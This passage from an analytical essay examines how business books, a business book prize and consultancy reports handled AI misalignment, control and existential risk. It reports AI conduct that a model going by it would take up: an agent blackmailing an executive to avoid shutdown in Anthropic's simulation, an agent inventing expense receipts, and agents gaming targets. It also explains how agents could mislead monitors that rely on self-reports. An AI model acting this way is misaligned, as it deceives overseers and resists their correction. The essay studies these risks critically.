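This account leaves out the machine's own goal. In the payment example, the system's only goal is accuracy. If the bank told an AI agent to reduce recorded fraud losses, the agent could, for example, classify disputed payments as customers' mistakes, much as the insurer's agent closed complaints nobody had dealt with. Checking the accuracy of its predictions would not reveal this.

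Agrawal and his co-authors write about "reward function engineering", the job of deciding what a machine should value in each situation, and expect more people to do it as prediction improves. They present it as skilled work that a company needs done, but say much less about a capable system that pursues a badly chosen reward against its owner's interests.

The prediction view can also present AI as a way to reduce risk. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, find that better prediction may replace some of the precautions organisations already take. For example, a shop that cannot predict demand might keep 100 spare units in its storeroom, but only 20 if it has a good forecast. The shop saves money and rarely runs out. Its directors could reasonably conclude that AI has made it safer, although it has 80 fewer spare units to rely on if the forecast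 fails.

This account describes the systems of 2018 fairly well. The authors limited their claim to "the current generation of AI", which they said provided tools for prediction "and little else". Kotlikoff (2019), in *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?*, objected that the book never defines AI precisely, and that older navigation software could find the shortest route by calculation, without prediction. The limit on the authors' claim matters more now that companies buy agents that plan and act. A manager who still relies on the 2018 account will understand why an agent makes errors, but may not ask what it is trying to achieve.

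### What one economist told two audiences

The first note to the second chapter of *Prediction Machines* cites one of the larger warnings about AI, a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the article publicly committed him to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

The book ends by answering five large questions about AI, mostly in a word or two. The authors answer "Will the world end?" by saying that the reader still has time to read the book. Kotlikoff, who quoted the answers in his 2019 review, thought they amounted to "We don't know" and "What me worry?" He did not complain that the authors had treated human extinction as a joke. His own fears were about wages and government surveillance. He called the book terrifying once readers considered what governments could do with AI predictions,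 but still thought business leaders must read it.

Gans was working on the question seriously at the same time. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), he builds a mathematical model of Bostrom's paperclip machine. He starts from the principal-agent problem, in which one party must get another with different goals to act in its interest. Directors know this problem well from supervising chief executives. Economists usually recommend better incentives or closer monitoring, but Gans says these are too imperfect to remove very large risks, and that the only sure protection against a powerful agent is to "remove their agency altogether".

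Gans (2023) then applies the same difficulty to the machine in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a 2018 column that a blog reposted five years later. To take over the world's resources, the paperclip AI would first need the ability to acquire power, which in his model it gets by switching on another AI devoted to that purpose. The new AI would then have power over the old one as well as over people, and the old one could control it no better than people could. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would leave the new AI switched off. Gans concludes that the catastrophe is less likely than non-economists believe, and that people who deliberately build power-seeking AI may be the greater threat.

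The argument is clever, but it depends heavily on the second AI being a separate agent with a different goal. A machine that could add new abilities to itself while keeping its goal would not face the problem, and neither would one that was better than people at checking its successors' goals. Gans acknowledges that his result holds only under certain designs. The model supports his claim to have found a reason for some reassurance, but not much more.

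In 2018 Gans published a formal analysis of human extinction for economists, while *Prediction Machines*, the book he co-wrote for managers, made a joke about it. In the column he writes that economists had neglected loss of control and concentrated on "more mundane" advances in machine learning, and he cites *Prediction Machines* as an example. No scoring system required him and his co-authors to leave the subject out. They probably judged, as most authors would, that managers were reading to learn how to use the technology, which was sensible for readers at banks and retailers.

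### Manuals for companies

Paul Daugherty and James Wilson of the consultancy Accenture published *Human + Machine* in 2018. They argue that companies gain most when people and machines work together, and they describe the new jobs this will create, including "sustainers" who keep AI systems working safely and responsibly. In a *Harvard Business Review* article that year, they give the examples of engineers who stop industrial robots from injuring the people beside them and ethics managers who investigate a credit system that discriminates. Making a named person responsible for harm is good advice, but these examples are accidents and unfair decisions. The sustainers' job does not include dealing with a system that scores well on the measures set for it by defeating their purpose.

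In *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020), Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School set aside human-level AI. They argue that even quite limited AI, which they call weak AI, is enough to transform a business that organises its data and operations around it. Events proved them right, and the point was useful to managers in 2020. A chapter on ethics covers bias, computer security, the power of large platforms and the way digital systems amplify harm.

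Authors explain the danger of recommendation software on social media differently. Iansiti and Lakhani treat it mainly as a problem of scale, because an unchecked algorithm can spread misinformation to an enormous number of people. Russell treats it as an example of misalignment. He argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will learn to change users' preferences, since people with more extreme views are easier to predict. A company that accepted the first explanation would hire moderators, while one that accepted the second would change what the algorithm maximises. Russell also blames such algorithms for reviving fascism, which is far harder to establish, but a board can see his point about clicks without accepting that claim.

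*Rewired* (2023), by Eric Lamarre, Kate Smaje and Rodney Zemmel of McKinsey, is the most practical of the manuals. It guides a company through strategy, talent, ways of working, technology, data and adoption, and treats risk as a matter of "digital trust", the confidence of customers and regulators that the company handles data and AI properly. The book appeared in June, a few weeks after hundreds of AI experts signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, so it could not have responded to the statement. Even if it had appeared later, its plan would have had little room for a danger that no client could manage.

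Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, discusses the risk of AI catastrophe in *Co-Intelligence* (2024). The second chapter, "Aligning the Alien", opens by accurately retelling Bostrom's paperclip story, with the AI renamed Clippy. Towards the end of the book, Mollick returns to superintelligence as the last of four possible futures. He doesn't dismiss the danger, but he chooses not to dwell on it because he thinks talk of apocalypse turns AI into something a few dozen executives and officials decide whether to build, leaving everyone else with no say. He would rather readers think about bias, copyright, misuse and AI's effects on their own work.

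Mollick's reason for changing the subject is better than most, and it applies to nearly all of his readers, but not to the few dozen executives he mentions or the directors who supervise them. He says that companies, governments, researchers and the public must work together to keep AI aligned with human interests. That is reasonable, but a board can't put it on its agenda.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who was on Microsoft's board, published *Superagency* with Greg Beato in January 2025. They sort opinion about AI into four camps: Doomers, who fear that superintelligent machines will destroy humanity; Gloomers, who stress nearer harms such as job losses; Zoomers, who want no restraint; and Bloomers, who are hopeful but favour some care. Hoffman, who counts himself a Bloomer, argues for releasing AI to many people in stages and correcting mistakes as they appear. This safety method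 works well for errors that people notice and survive. A Doomer would object that people might neither notice nor survive the worst error, and the comic names make that objection sound like a matter of temperament.

### What the business book prize rewarded

Since 2005, the *Financial Times* has given an annual award for the best business book. McKinsey co-sponsored it from 2014 to 2021, and the bank Standard Chartered does so now. The judges look for the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues" (quoted in Roush, 2026, *FT announces shortlist for Business Book of the Year*). Of the 72 books they shortlisted between 2015 and 2026, eight were mainly about AI, on a fairly strict count.

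| Year | Book | Result | Main risk discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Martin Ford, *The Rise of the Robots* | Won | Mass unemployment |
| 2020 | Daniel Susskind, *A World Without Work* | Shortlisted | Too little paid work |
| 2023 | Suleyman and Bhaskar, *The Coming Wave* | Shortlisted | Loss of control over powerful technology, and its misuse |
| 2024 | Parmy Olson, *Supremacy* | Won | A few companies gaining power in a race |
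| 2025 | Stephen Witt, *The Thinking Machine* | Won | Mostly commercial: Nvidia's gamble on AI chips |
| 2026 | Sebastian Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | Won | The pursuit of superintelligence, through the life of one developer |
| 2026 | Katrina Manson, *Project Maven* | Shortlisted | AI in warfare |
| 2026 | Carissa Véliz, *Prophecy* | Shortlisted | Power over people through prediction |

A looser count would include Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), on companies that profit from personal data, and Chris Miller's *Chip War*, the 2022 winner, though neither is about machines with the wrong goals.

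Until 2023, the danger described in the shortlisted AI books was to jobs. After that, the books' subject changed and AI received more attention, with an AI book winning three years in a row. The judges may have been following a fashion of the kind management scholars describe, but AI had also become much more capable and far more companies were using it. The list doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

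Only one of the ten books compared here, *The Coming Wave*, made the Business Book of the Year shortlist. *Superintelligence* did not make it in 2014, nor did *Human Compatible* in 2019, and no manual appeared in any year. Schaub's *Business Book of the Year Longlist Revealed* gives the full longlist for 2025, which includes Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and soon took him back. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not on the 2025 longlist, though its publisher may never have entered it.

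The judges seem to prefer stories about people. Olson follows the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind, Witt writes about Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, and Mallaby writes about DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year*, Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and also spoke to his rivals and his estranged co-founder. Such books can give a director the warnings more directly than any manual does, because the founders themselves talk about the dangers of AI. Witt reports that Huang lost his temper when asked about them. A director would learn more from the three books about the people building advanced AI than about what to ask them in a board meeting.

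The prize is a poor guide to how much publishers were producing. Andrew Hill, its organiser, told Roell (2025), in *The Best Business Books of 2025*, that publishers had entered more than 500 books that year. About half of the 16 on the longlist had some link to technology, he said, and he and his colleagues had to make sure the list was not entirely about it. He also said that AI books may date quickly, which counts against them because judges want a winner that will last. Both pressures reduce the number of AI books chosen, and the second affects manuals most.

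Little evidence suggests that McKinsey's sponsorship affected the results. In 2015, when the firm was a sponsor, the judges chose Ford's book, which warned that automation would put huge numbers of people out of work. That was an awkward message for a consultancy that helps companies automate. *The Coming Wave* reached the shortlist two years after McKinsey stopped sponsoring the award, but the release of ChatGPT in between is enough to explain its selection.

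The award is evidence of what a panel of senior business people and journalists thought worth a manager's time, and until 2023 that did not include the loss of human control over AI. It does not show what directors read. Bestseller lists don't show this either, because they record purchases, and many people who buy a book never finish it. Some directors will have learned Bostrom's argument from a newspaper column or a colleague, while others may have read every winner and changed nothing at their company.

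### How the ten books compare

Nothing required the six advisory books to multiply likelihood by impact, yet the only way they gave boards to act on extreme harm was Hoffman's staged releases. Scoring therefore can't be the main reason for the lack of guidance, at least in books. The idea that advisers write about what they can sell fits Accenture and McKinsey. It fits Mollick less well, and it doesn't explain why Gans treated the subject so differently for two audiences. A simpler explanation, which fits more of the cases, is that these writers were addressing companies that use AI and had no technique to offer them against human extinction. Even Russell, who badly wanted such a technique, didn't have one in 2019.

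Any company that gives an agent a target can suffer from misalignment, and independent checks on the agent's work would help. The manuals' thin coverage of misalignment has probably harmed their readers more than the omission of extinction.

The verdicts below apply to each book's main advice, not to passing remarks such as one about robots in films. "For developers" means that only a company building AI could act on the advice. *Human Compatible* is rated "diluted" only because it recommends no action for directors.

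| Book | Misalignment | Existential risk | What a board could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Absorbed, for developers | Absorbed, for developers | Tripwires; a pledge to share extreme profits |
| *Human Compatible* (2019) | Diluted | Diluted | Nothing ready to adopt, by Russell's own account |
| *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Absorbed, for developers | Absorbed, for developers | A fixed share of research spending for safety; outside audits |
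| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Absorbed, for developers | Absorbed, for developers | Stop, and support a treaty |
| *Prediction Machines* (2018) | Diluted | Diluted | Checks for bias, bad data and attacks |
| *Human + Machine* (2018) | Diluted | Left out | Named staff responsible for safety and ethics |
| *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020) | Diluted | Left out | Attention to harms that spread at scale |
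| *Rewired* (2023) | Left out | Left out | A programme for digital trust |
| *Co-Intelligence* (2024) | Diluted | Diluted | Human checks on AI's work |
| *Superagency* (2025) | Diluted | Diluted | Release in stages and correct mistakes |

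## Consultancy reports for executives

McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), two of the largest strategy consultancies, publish free reports every few months, mostly for the executives who prepare board papers. A manager who has no time for a 300-page book may still read a ten-page report. Because new reports come out so often, their dates show fairly closely when each danger entered the advice that executives read.

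### Five sources of risk in 2019

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, gave AI a prominent place in its *Global Risks Report* of 2017. Experts and business leaders surveyed by the Forum ranked AI and robotics highest among 12 emerging technologies for possible negative consequences. The ranking does not show which consequences they had in mind. Some may have been thinking of unemployment, and others of autonomous weapons or a machine that nobody could switch off.

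Two years later, three senior partners at McKinsey described in more detail what could go wrong. In *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, Cheatham, Javanmardian and Samandari (2019) traced AI risks to five sources, which they called "pain points".

| Source of risk | One of their examples |
|---|---|
| Data difficulties | A patient's name is missing from one part of a medical record but still appears in the doctor's notes |
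| Technology troubles | A bank's compliance software misses trading problems because its data no longer include every trade |
| Security snags | Fraudsters combine harmless-looking customer data to create false identities |
| Models misbehaving | A model combines postcodes and incomes in a way that discriminates against a protected group |
| Interaction issues | The operator of a heavy machine is too slow to override the system |

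The three partners use "models misbehaving" to mean models that produce biased results, become unstable, or leave people with no way to respond to a decision, as when a bank refuses someone a loan and the applicant can't find out what to change. They don't mean misalignment, though the phrase sounds like it. The insurer's agent described earlier, which closed complaints that nobody had dealt with, would pass all three checks because it would treat every group of customers alike, work reliably, and leave unhappy customers able to complain again.

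Cheatham and colleagues limit themselves to first-order consequences, meaning harms that come directly from developing AI, misapplying it or mishandling its data. They name two subjects that this limit excludes, job losses from automation and the gradual loss of human skills, such as a doctor's ability to diagnose. They do not mention loss of control, even among the exclusions, so a careful reader would not know that the article omitted the danger to which Stuart Russell devoted *Human Compatible* six months later.

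Despite the omission, the partners are willing to discuss serious harm. They warn that people could die if a medical algorithm fails, and that an enemy could compromise national security by feeding false information to a military AI system. Their list of what is at stake covers individuals and society as well as companies, and includes political stability and infrastructure. Their main example is narrower. When a European bank ranked its AI risks, poor or biased product recommendations came unexpectedly close to the top because they could lead to customer losses, a public backlash and fines.

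Some of their advice was substantive. One bank wanted to know how a model reached its credit decisions about customers, so it banned the most complicated and opaque kinds of model and accepted less accurate predictions. Michael Power's theory of risk management predicts procedures that protect a company's reputation without restraining what it does, but this rule clearly restricted which models the bank could use. It would also have helped with misalignment, since people can check a simple model's reasoning more easily.

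The European bank also required a fallback plan in case a model's performance "drifted", meaning it became less accurate. The bank presented these plans to the board's risk committee as part of its regular reviews. BCG used the word in a quite different sense in 2025.

### Stuart Russell's conversation with McKinsey

McKinsey's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society* (January 2020) accurately describes the problem that the firm's partners had left out. It is a conversation between Russell and James Manyika, then co-chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm.

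Russell repeats his book's argument that a fixed objective helps people only if they have stated exactly what they want. His example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved. He adds that a machine with such an objective will act to prevent people from switching it off. Greater intelligence makes these problems worse because the machine becomes harder to stop and affects more of the world. Russell thinks people are most likely to lose control if they keep making machines more capable while giving them fixed objectives.

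He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want. If the owner of such a machine wanted a coffee in an expensive Paris hotel and the only one available cost €13, the machine would ask whether the owner still wanted it or would rather wait for a cheaper one.

In an invented example of why such a machine would ask, it estimates a 70% chance that the owner would be happy with the expensive coffee (worth 4 points) and a 30% chance that the owner would be annoyed (worth −8).

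| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Buys the coffee without asking | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 8 = 0.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Asks, and buys only if the owner agrees | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |

Asking is best, and the same reasoning applies to the off switch. If a person reaches for the switch, the machine's plan was probably bad, so the machine has a reason to let the person stop it. A machine with the fixed objective of fetching one coffee scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the owner thinks of the price, so asking first or being switched off can only lower its score.

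The benefit of asking shrinks as the machine becomes more certain of the answer. If it were 99% sure the owner would be happy, buying without asking would be worth 3.88 and asking first would be worth 3.96. If a question irritated the owner even briefly, the machine might not ask. Russell's proposal therefore depends on machines that stay uncertain for the right reasons. Building them is a research problem, and a company could not buy one.

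McKinsey also turned the conversation into a podcast, *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*. The presenter, David DeLallo, asks how people can avoid a scenario in which robots "can and do take over", a question few texts for executives have put so directly. DeLallo thinks halting development would be unwise and probably impossible, and Russell says it would cost humanity the benefits of a golden age.

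A few seconds later, DeLallo compares the habit of asking permission to a "shut-off switch" and tells listeners that people could therefore stop such a machine whenever they liked. Russell had made a more modest claim about how a machine would behave if someone built it on his principles. Management scholars expect an idea to change as it passes from one group to another, as this one did.

An executive who listened to the end would have understood misalignment better than from almost any manual, but would have found little to do. Russell hoped to change the field by rewriting his textbook and building demonstrations, such as social media software that asks before taking actions with uncertain effects on people. A social media company could have tried that, but a bank or a retailer had no obvious next step. By the test used for the books, McKinsey diluted both concerns here, as Russell's own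 book did, because it explained the danger faithfully but gave executives no action to take.

If consultancies wrote only about dangers for which they could sell a remedy, McKinsey would have had no reason to publish its conversation with Russell. The conversation therefore counts against that explanation for why other reports left out such risks. McKinsey presented his ideas as an interview with an interesting author, which was a smaller commitment than using them in the frameworks that its consultants give to clients.

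### The lists of 2020 and 2021

Marsh McLennan, an insurance broking and consulting group, helped the World Economic Forum produce the 2017 risk report. In October 2020 it published its own guide for companies, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in which Hoster, Riddell and Smith-Bingham divide the risks of AI into near-term financial harm and lasting damage to reputation. The financial risks are wasted investment, decisions that nobody can explain, and cyberattacks. The reputational risks are misuse of personal information, biased results, and public anger over unemployment and inequality.

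The list judges every harm by its effect on the client, as one would expect from advisers. Even mass unemployment appears as a threat to the company's reputation. But the method was more thorough than the list suggests. Hoster and colleagues reviewed more than 60 published frameworks for governing AI, from governments, researchers, think tanks and companies, and drew from them five things a company should attend to: intent, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. They noticed that companies' own frameworks favoured voluntary measures and gave less attention than others to intent and accountability. They thought this approach might leave companies exposed if something went wrong.

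Under "intent", the guide asks a company to show that an AI system's decisions match its declared purpose. This check could have caught the problem with the insurer's agent if someone had compared its work with the purpose of settling complaints, and not just with the number still open. The guide also warns that self-learning systems can produce results that are hard to predict, and that harmful results may reinforce themselves and go unnoticed until it is too late. These passages come close to describing misalignment, but the guide treats the cause as an undetected error and never as a goal the machine pursues.

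In 2021, more than a year after Russell's ideas appeared on its website, McKinsey published *Getting to know—and manage—your biggest AI risks*, which sets out a grid of six types of risk and six business contexts. The types are privacy, security, fairness, transparency, safety and performance, and third-party risks. The contexts range from data and model training to contracts, regulation and company culture. A team of lawyers, risk managers and data scientists goes through the 36 combinations and writes down what could go wrong in each.

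The grid has no type for loss of control and does not use Russell's explanation. The nearest type, safety and performance, covers systems that break a contract or injure an employee because a company implemented or tested them badly. Russell worried about a machine that performs extremely well, so even a team member who had heard the podcast would have had no natural place for his warning in the exercise.

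After listing the risks, the team ranks them, and here the framework improves on the scores from 1 to 5 that many risk registers use. McKinsey recommends the Hand formula, a rule that an American judge devised for negligence cases. A company is negligent if the cost of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

McKinsey gives the example of a maker of driverless trucks that might hit herds of migrating animals. The company could spend $10 million on data and a model that recognises herds. Without the model, it expects 20 accidents a year. If a quarter of them involve deaths, 15 accidents would cost $100,000 each and five would cost $4 million each, a total of $21.5 million. The company should therefore pay for the model. However, it would save the full $21.5 million only if the model prevented every accident. If the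 model prevented half of them, it would save $10.75 million in the first year, barely more than it cost.

This formula would give an extreme harm much more weight than a risk matrix does, because it has no top band that groups all large losses together and it counts losses to strangers as well as to shareholders. The hypothetical AI developer described earlier, with a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, would face an expected loss of $10 billion, and the formula would justify spending up to that amount to remove the danger. McKinsey had recommended a method that could rank such a catastrophe first, but the list it gave its clients did not include it.

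The way the team builds the list makes it hard to add a danger that has never occurred. McKinsey suggests consulting databases of past AI incidents, because an AI system that caused liability once is more likely to do so again in similar circumstances. McKinsey also suggests rewarding staff for finding less obvious risks, and an imaginative employee at an AI company might have raised such a danger in response. For most of McKinsey's clients in 2021, the six types of risk were a sensible place to start, and a company that worked through them would probably have found real problems with its data.

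### A thesis on the Big Four

A few well-known reports may not be typical. Bruno and Skoglund (2024) tried to be more systematic in their master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, *Analyzing the themes of Artificial Intelligence as framed by the Big Four*. The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, accounting firms that also run very large consulting businesses. Bruno and Skoglund wrote that they knew of little earlier research on how these firms present AI.

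The students searched the firms' global websites for English documents on AI from 2021 to April 2024 and kept 66, leaving out those that only mentioned AI or merely promoted a service. After a first reading, they chose five categories: benefits, risks and challenges, employees' dealings with AI, ethics, and regulation. They listed keywords for each category, with some help from ChatGPT. A program then calculated what share of each document's words were keywords for each category, and the students took the five highest-scoring documents in each. Of the resulting 25, eight came from EY, eight from PwC, five from KPMG and four from Deloitte. More than half dated from 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release.

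The students labelled the passages that seemed important in these 25 documents and grouped the labels into 22 provisional themes, which they then reduced to 12. The final themes include ethics, competitive advantage, productivity, cybersecurity and privacy, data quality, governance, and regulation. None of the 12 is loss of control or misalignment. Under ethics, Bruno and Skoglund list seven concerns from a 2022 Deloitte document, including unexplained decisions, bias, surveillance, manipulation and unsafe systems. The phrase "safety concerns about AI-powered systems" could conceivably cover a system with the wrong goal, but it is too general to tell.

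One theme the students dropped was "Other Risks", which they considered too general and lacking in meaningful content. If any firm had included a paragraph on losing control of AI, it might well have ended up there. The sampling also worked against rare subjects, because documents scored highly for using the expected words often. A page about human extinction in a long report on regulation would not have raised the report's score. The students acknowledged that their keyword lists might have left out relevant words.

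The two students' thesis is good evidence that the Big Four wrote mainly about trust, productivity, security and compliance in these years. It can't establish that the firms never mentioned existential risk, because the sample was small and the students were not looking for extreme harms. Checking that would require searching all 66 documents for mentions of existential risk, and preferably a much larger collection.

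### BCG's account of goal drift

By the end of 2025, many clients were buying AI agents, and their advisers began to write about systems that pursue the wrong goal. *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (Kleppe, Mills and colleagues, 2025), a BCG report published in December, opens with a case from researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. An agent that had to turn expense receipts into a spreadsheet could not read the data, so it invented plausible entries, including restaurant names.

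This is misalignment on a small scale. The agent delivered a complete spreadsheet, and only someone who compared it with the receipts would have known it was false. Kleppe and colleagues conclude that false records on a large scale would bring a company penalties for false accounting.

They call the general problem goal drift. An agent may "optimize for unintended metrics", for instance by reducing cost and ignoring safety. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent schedules patients so as to treat as many as possible. It may then favour easy cases over critical ones, which would make the hospital's figures look excellent. If a minor case takes 10 minutes and an urgent one takes an hour, an agent that earns one point per patient can earn 48 points in an eight-hour day from minor cases and only eight from urgent ones.

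Kleppe and colleagues explain why agents raise the danger. An agent's memory can become corrupted. The agent also makes its own plans, acts through the company's systems and adjusts its behaviour as it works, so a system that passed every check on the first day may have changed considerably within a few days. It can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. When several agents work together, an error can spread between them, or they may all adopt the same harmful strategy.

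Under the report's four-part framework, companies should classify the new risks within their existing risk system, test groups of agents in realistic conditions before using them, monitor their behaviour continuously, and prepare for failure so that people can take over if an agent has to go offline. The framework leads to six questions for chief executives, including whether the company knows where agents operate in its business and whether it can fail safely when an agent inevitably fails.

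Two pieces of advice go further than the framework. A company should first ask whether it needs an agent at all, because other kinds of AI can sometimes provide 95% of the benefit with less risk. It should also decide in advance which areas will be off limits to agents. A hospital, for example, might let them talk to patients and staff but not access patient records. Executives can make both decisions, and both limit the harm from a misaligned agent even if nobody detects the misalignment. By this report's usual three questions, BCG absorbed misalignment, at least as it affects the agents companies were then using.

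The word "drift" is still a problem because it suggests an agent that starts with the right goal and gradually moves away from it. Kleppe and colleagues base their monitoring advice on the same idea. They tell companies to record an agent's behaviour before deployment and watch for departures from that baseline, but an agent that had the wrong goal from the beginning would show none. The agent that invented receipts had not drifted, and if it had also invented them throughout its trial period, the later inventions would have looked normal.

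The monitoring also depends partly on agents' reports of their own activity, which the company's systems compare with expected activity. This should work well for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but it is less reliable for the kind researchers worry about most, which might report only what its supervisors want to see. BCG's dashboard would need evidence the agent could not have written, such as the original receipts.

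The report also presents people as the main source of bad intentions. In a section for technology chiefs, Kleppe and colleagues describe eight kinds of attack, including one in which a criminal changes a customer service agent's goal so that it issues as many refunds as possible. Such attacks are a real danger, and companies know how to think about them. But a reader who remembered only this part would expect an agent to turn against the company when an outsider interfered with it.

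The consultants conclude optimistically that it would be easy for companies to decide that agents are not worth the risk, but "this would be a mistake". They cite a survey that BCG ran with *MIT Sloan Management Review*, in which 35% of organisations had adopted agents and 44% planned to do so soon. Abrahamson's theory of management fashion would lead us to expect this appeal to popularity, which does not establish that any particular company would lose by waiting. The advice may still have been right for many clients, since an agent that schedules deliveries can do a lot of good and only limited harm.

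The term changed again when InvestmentNews' *AI is the future of financial services* passed BCG's warning on to financial advisers as "goal drift and misalignment", meaning that a system might put speed or cost before compliance. What the agent neglects differs by industry, from urgent patients in a hospital to the rules in a bank. Translation theory predicts this kind of change, and here the meaning survived quite well, because an agent that ignores the rules to save money does have the wrong goal.

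### McKinsey's digital insiders

McKinsey used a different comparison two months before BCG's report. *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, its October 2025 playbook for technology chiefs, describes AI agents as "digital insiders". Like employees, they have access to the company's systems, and they can do harm unintentionally, through "poor alignment", or deliberately, if someone has compromised them.

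The comparison with insiders includes the possibility that an agent will mislead the company, which the word "drift" leaves out. A security department limits what each employee can open, keeps records that the employee cannot alter, and separates duties so that nobody can both request and approve a payment. It therefore does not have to take an employee's word that everything is in order. The same controls would give a company some protection against an agent that misled it.

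But McKinsey's two categories leave out the case at the centre of researchers' warnings, an agent that plans to act against its operators although no outsider has tampered with it. On McKinsey's account, an agent whose goals come from its own training can do harm only by accident. Russell had explained on the firm's own website that such harm need not be accidental, because a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from interfering.

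The playbook names five new risks, and poor alignment is not among them.

| New risk | McKinsey's example |
|---|---|
| Chained vulnerabilities | One agent counts a debt as income, and the next approves a bad loan |
| Cross-agent task escalation | A compromised scheduling agent obtains patients' records by claiming that a doctor asked for them |
| Synthetic identity | An attacker imitates an insurer's claims agent |
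| Untraceable data leakage | A customer service agent shares more personal data than necessary, and nothing records it |
| Corrupted data | An agent mislabels the results of a drug trial, and later agents rely on them |

All five are errors, attacks or leaks that a cybersecurity team would know roughly how to handle. None involves an agent successfully pursuing a goal that its owner would reject. Later passages recommend checking regularly that agents remain aligned with their purpose, rehearsing what to do if one departs from its objective or turns malicious, and having the means to isolate it and shut it down. Those would be good steps against misalignment, but the playbook dilutes the concern by presenting them as part of a security programme and never explaining what poor alignment is or why an agent might have it.

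McKinsey calls the arrival of an agentic workforce "inevitable" and estimates that agents could help unlock up to $4.4 trillion a year. It also reports that 80% of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, such as exposing data or entering systems without permission. A few months later, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, found that about 8% had reported an AI incident. The two questions were different, and the gap suggests that such figures depend heavily on what a company counts as an incident.

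In the same survey, 74% of the managers who responded considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. McKinsey now tells companies to worry about AI systems "doing the wrong thing" as well as saying it, which means taking unintended actions, misusing tools or exceeding limits. It has also added the control of agents to the model it uses to rate clients. Six years after the conversation, the firm's frameworks used Russell's vocabulary, but neither this model nor the playbook explained such behaviour by a fixed objective, as he had.

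McKinsey's *Trust in the age of agents*, a podcast from the same series as the playbook, comes close to making the argument again. Rich Isenberg, a partner at the firm, describes a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent had access to a company's emails. The agent read that an executive planned to shut it down, learned from his personal messages that he was having an affair, and tried to blackmail him into leaving it on. Isenberg tells the story fairly, and it is a clear example of a system resisting shutdown with no attacker involved.

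Isenberg then says that the "scariest failures" are those a company can't reconstruct because it didn't keep a record of the agent's work. Records are useful, but the company in the simulation had them. Its problem was an agent that was prepared to threaten someone to keep running. Isenberg's later advice, that companies should have kill switches that work without waiting for a person to decide, fits the story much better. He recommends these switches because agents work so fast, but they would also take the decision away from anyone an agent could blackmail.

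Asked about the worst that could happen, Isenberg recommends watching the original *Terminator* film. He also imagines a rogue agent taking over the operating system of every self-driving car. He then says that this would be very destructive "in the wrong hands", which changes the danger from a machine that nobody controls to one controlled by a criminal, and ends by asking what the company's plan is for reversing the damage. He usually compares an agent to a toddler at the top of the stairs, who needs a baby gate. The comparison is a vivid argument for firm limits, but it also implies that an agent is weaker and less cunning than the people looking after it, which was not at all true of the agent in the email simulation.

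### What survived in the business versions

The table compares the four fullest treatments with the main steps of the researchers' argument.

| Step in the argument | McKinsey's conversation with Russell (2020) | Kleppe and colleagues (2025) | McKinsey's playbook (2025) | McKinsey's podcast on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system pursues a goal nobody intended | Explained | Explained | Mentioned | Shown by an example |
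| It can do so while appearing to succeed | Explained | Shown by examples | Absent | Absent |
| It has a reason to avoid being switched off | Explained | Absent | Absent | Shown by an example |
| Humanity could lose control | Discussed | Absent | Absent | Raised through a film |
| Executives have something to do about it | Hardly anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Russell kept the whole argument but gave executives almost nothing to do. BCG and the playbook gave them a great deal to do but left out resistance to shutdown, the step that connects a badly chosen target to the larger danger. An agent that favours easy patients is only a scheduling problem if people can correct it once they notice, but a far more capable system with the same fault could resist being shut down, leaving nobody able to correct it.

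The podcast shows that a consultant can mention resistance to shutdown and still give practical advice. Kleppe and colleagues could have kept their framework unchanged and added one test of whether an agent interferes with attempts to stop it. The test would have required very little from a client and been useful even to a hospital.

The timing fits the idea that advisers write about dangers once they have a service to offer. In 2019 and 2021, consultants sold help with data, fairness and compliance, and they wrote about those subjects. By 2025 they were helping clients install agents, and they wrote about controlling them. McKinsey later formed an alliance with OpenAI to do more of this work. But agents were also new. Few companies in 2019 had software that could make and carry out its own plans with access to payments and customer records, so few readers would have needed a report on goal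 drift. The reports alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations, though BCG's advice to consider doing without an agent is slight evidence against the commercial one.

The consultancies were arguably right to address bias before misalignment. A bank in 2019 was much more likely to harm people through a biased lending model than through an AI system pursuing its own goals, and its managers could fix the lending model. By the end of 2025 misalignment had become an ordinary business problem, and the consultancies took it up within a reasonable time. Deloitte, which writes of risks "to the brand and bottom line", surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders and found that only 21% had a mature system for governing AI agents, while 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. Companies planning to use agents without such a system probably needed a list of their agents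 more urgently than a discussion of superintelligence.

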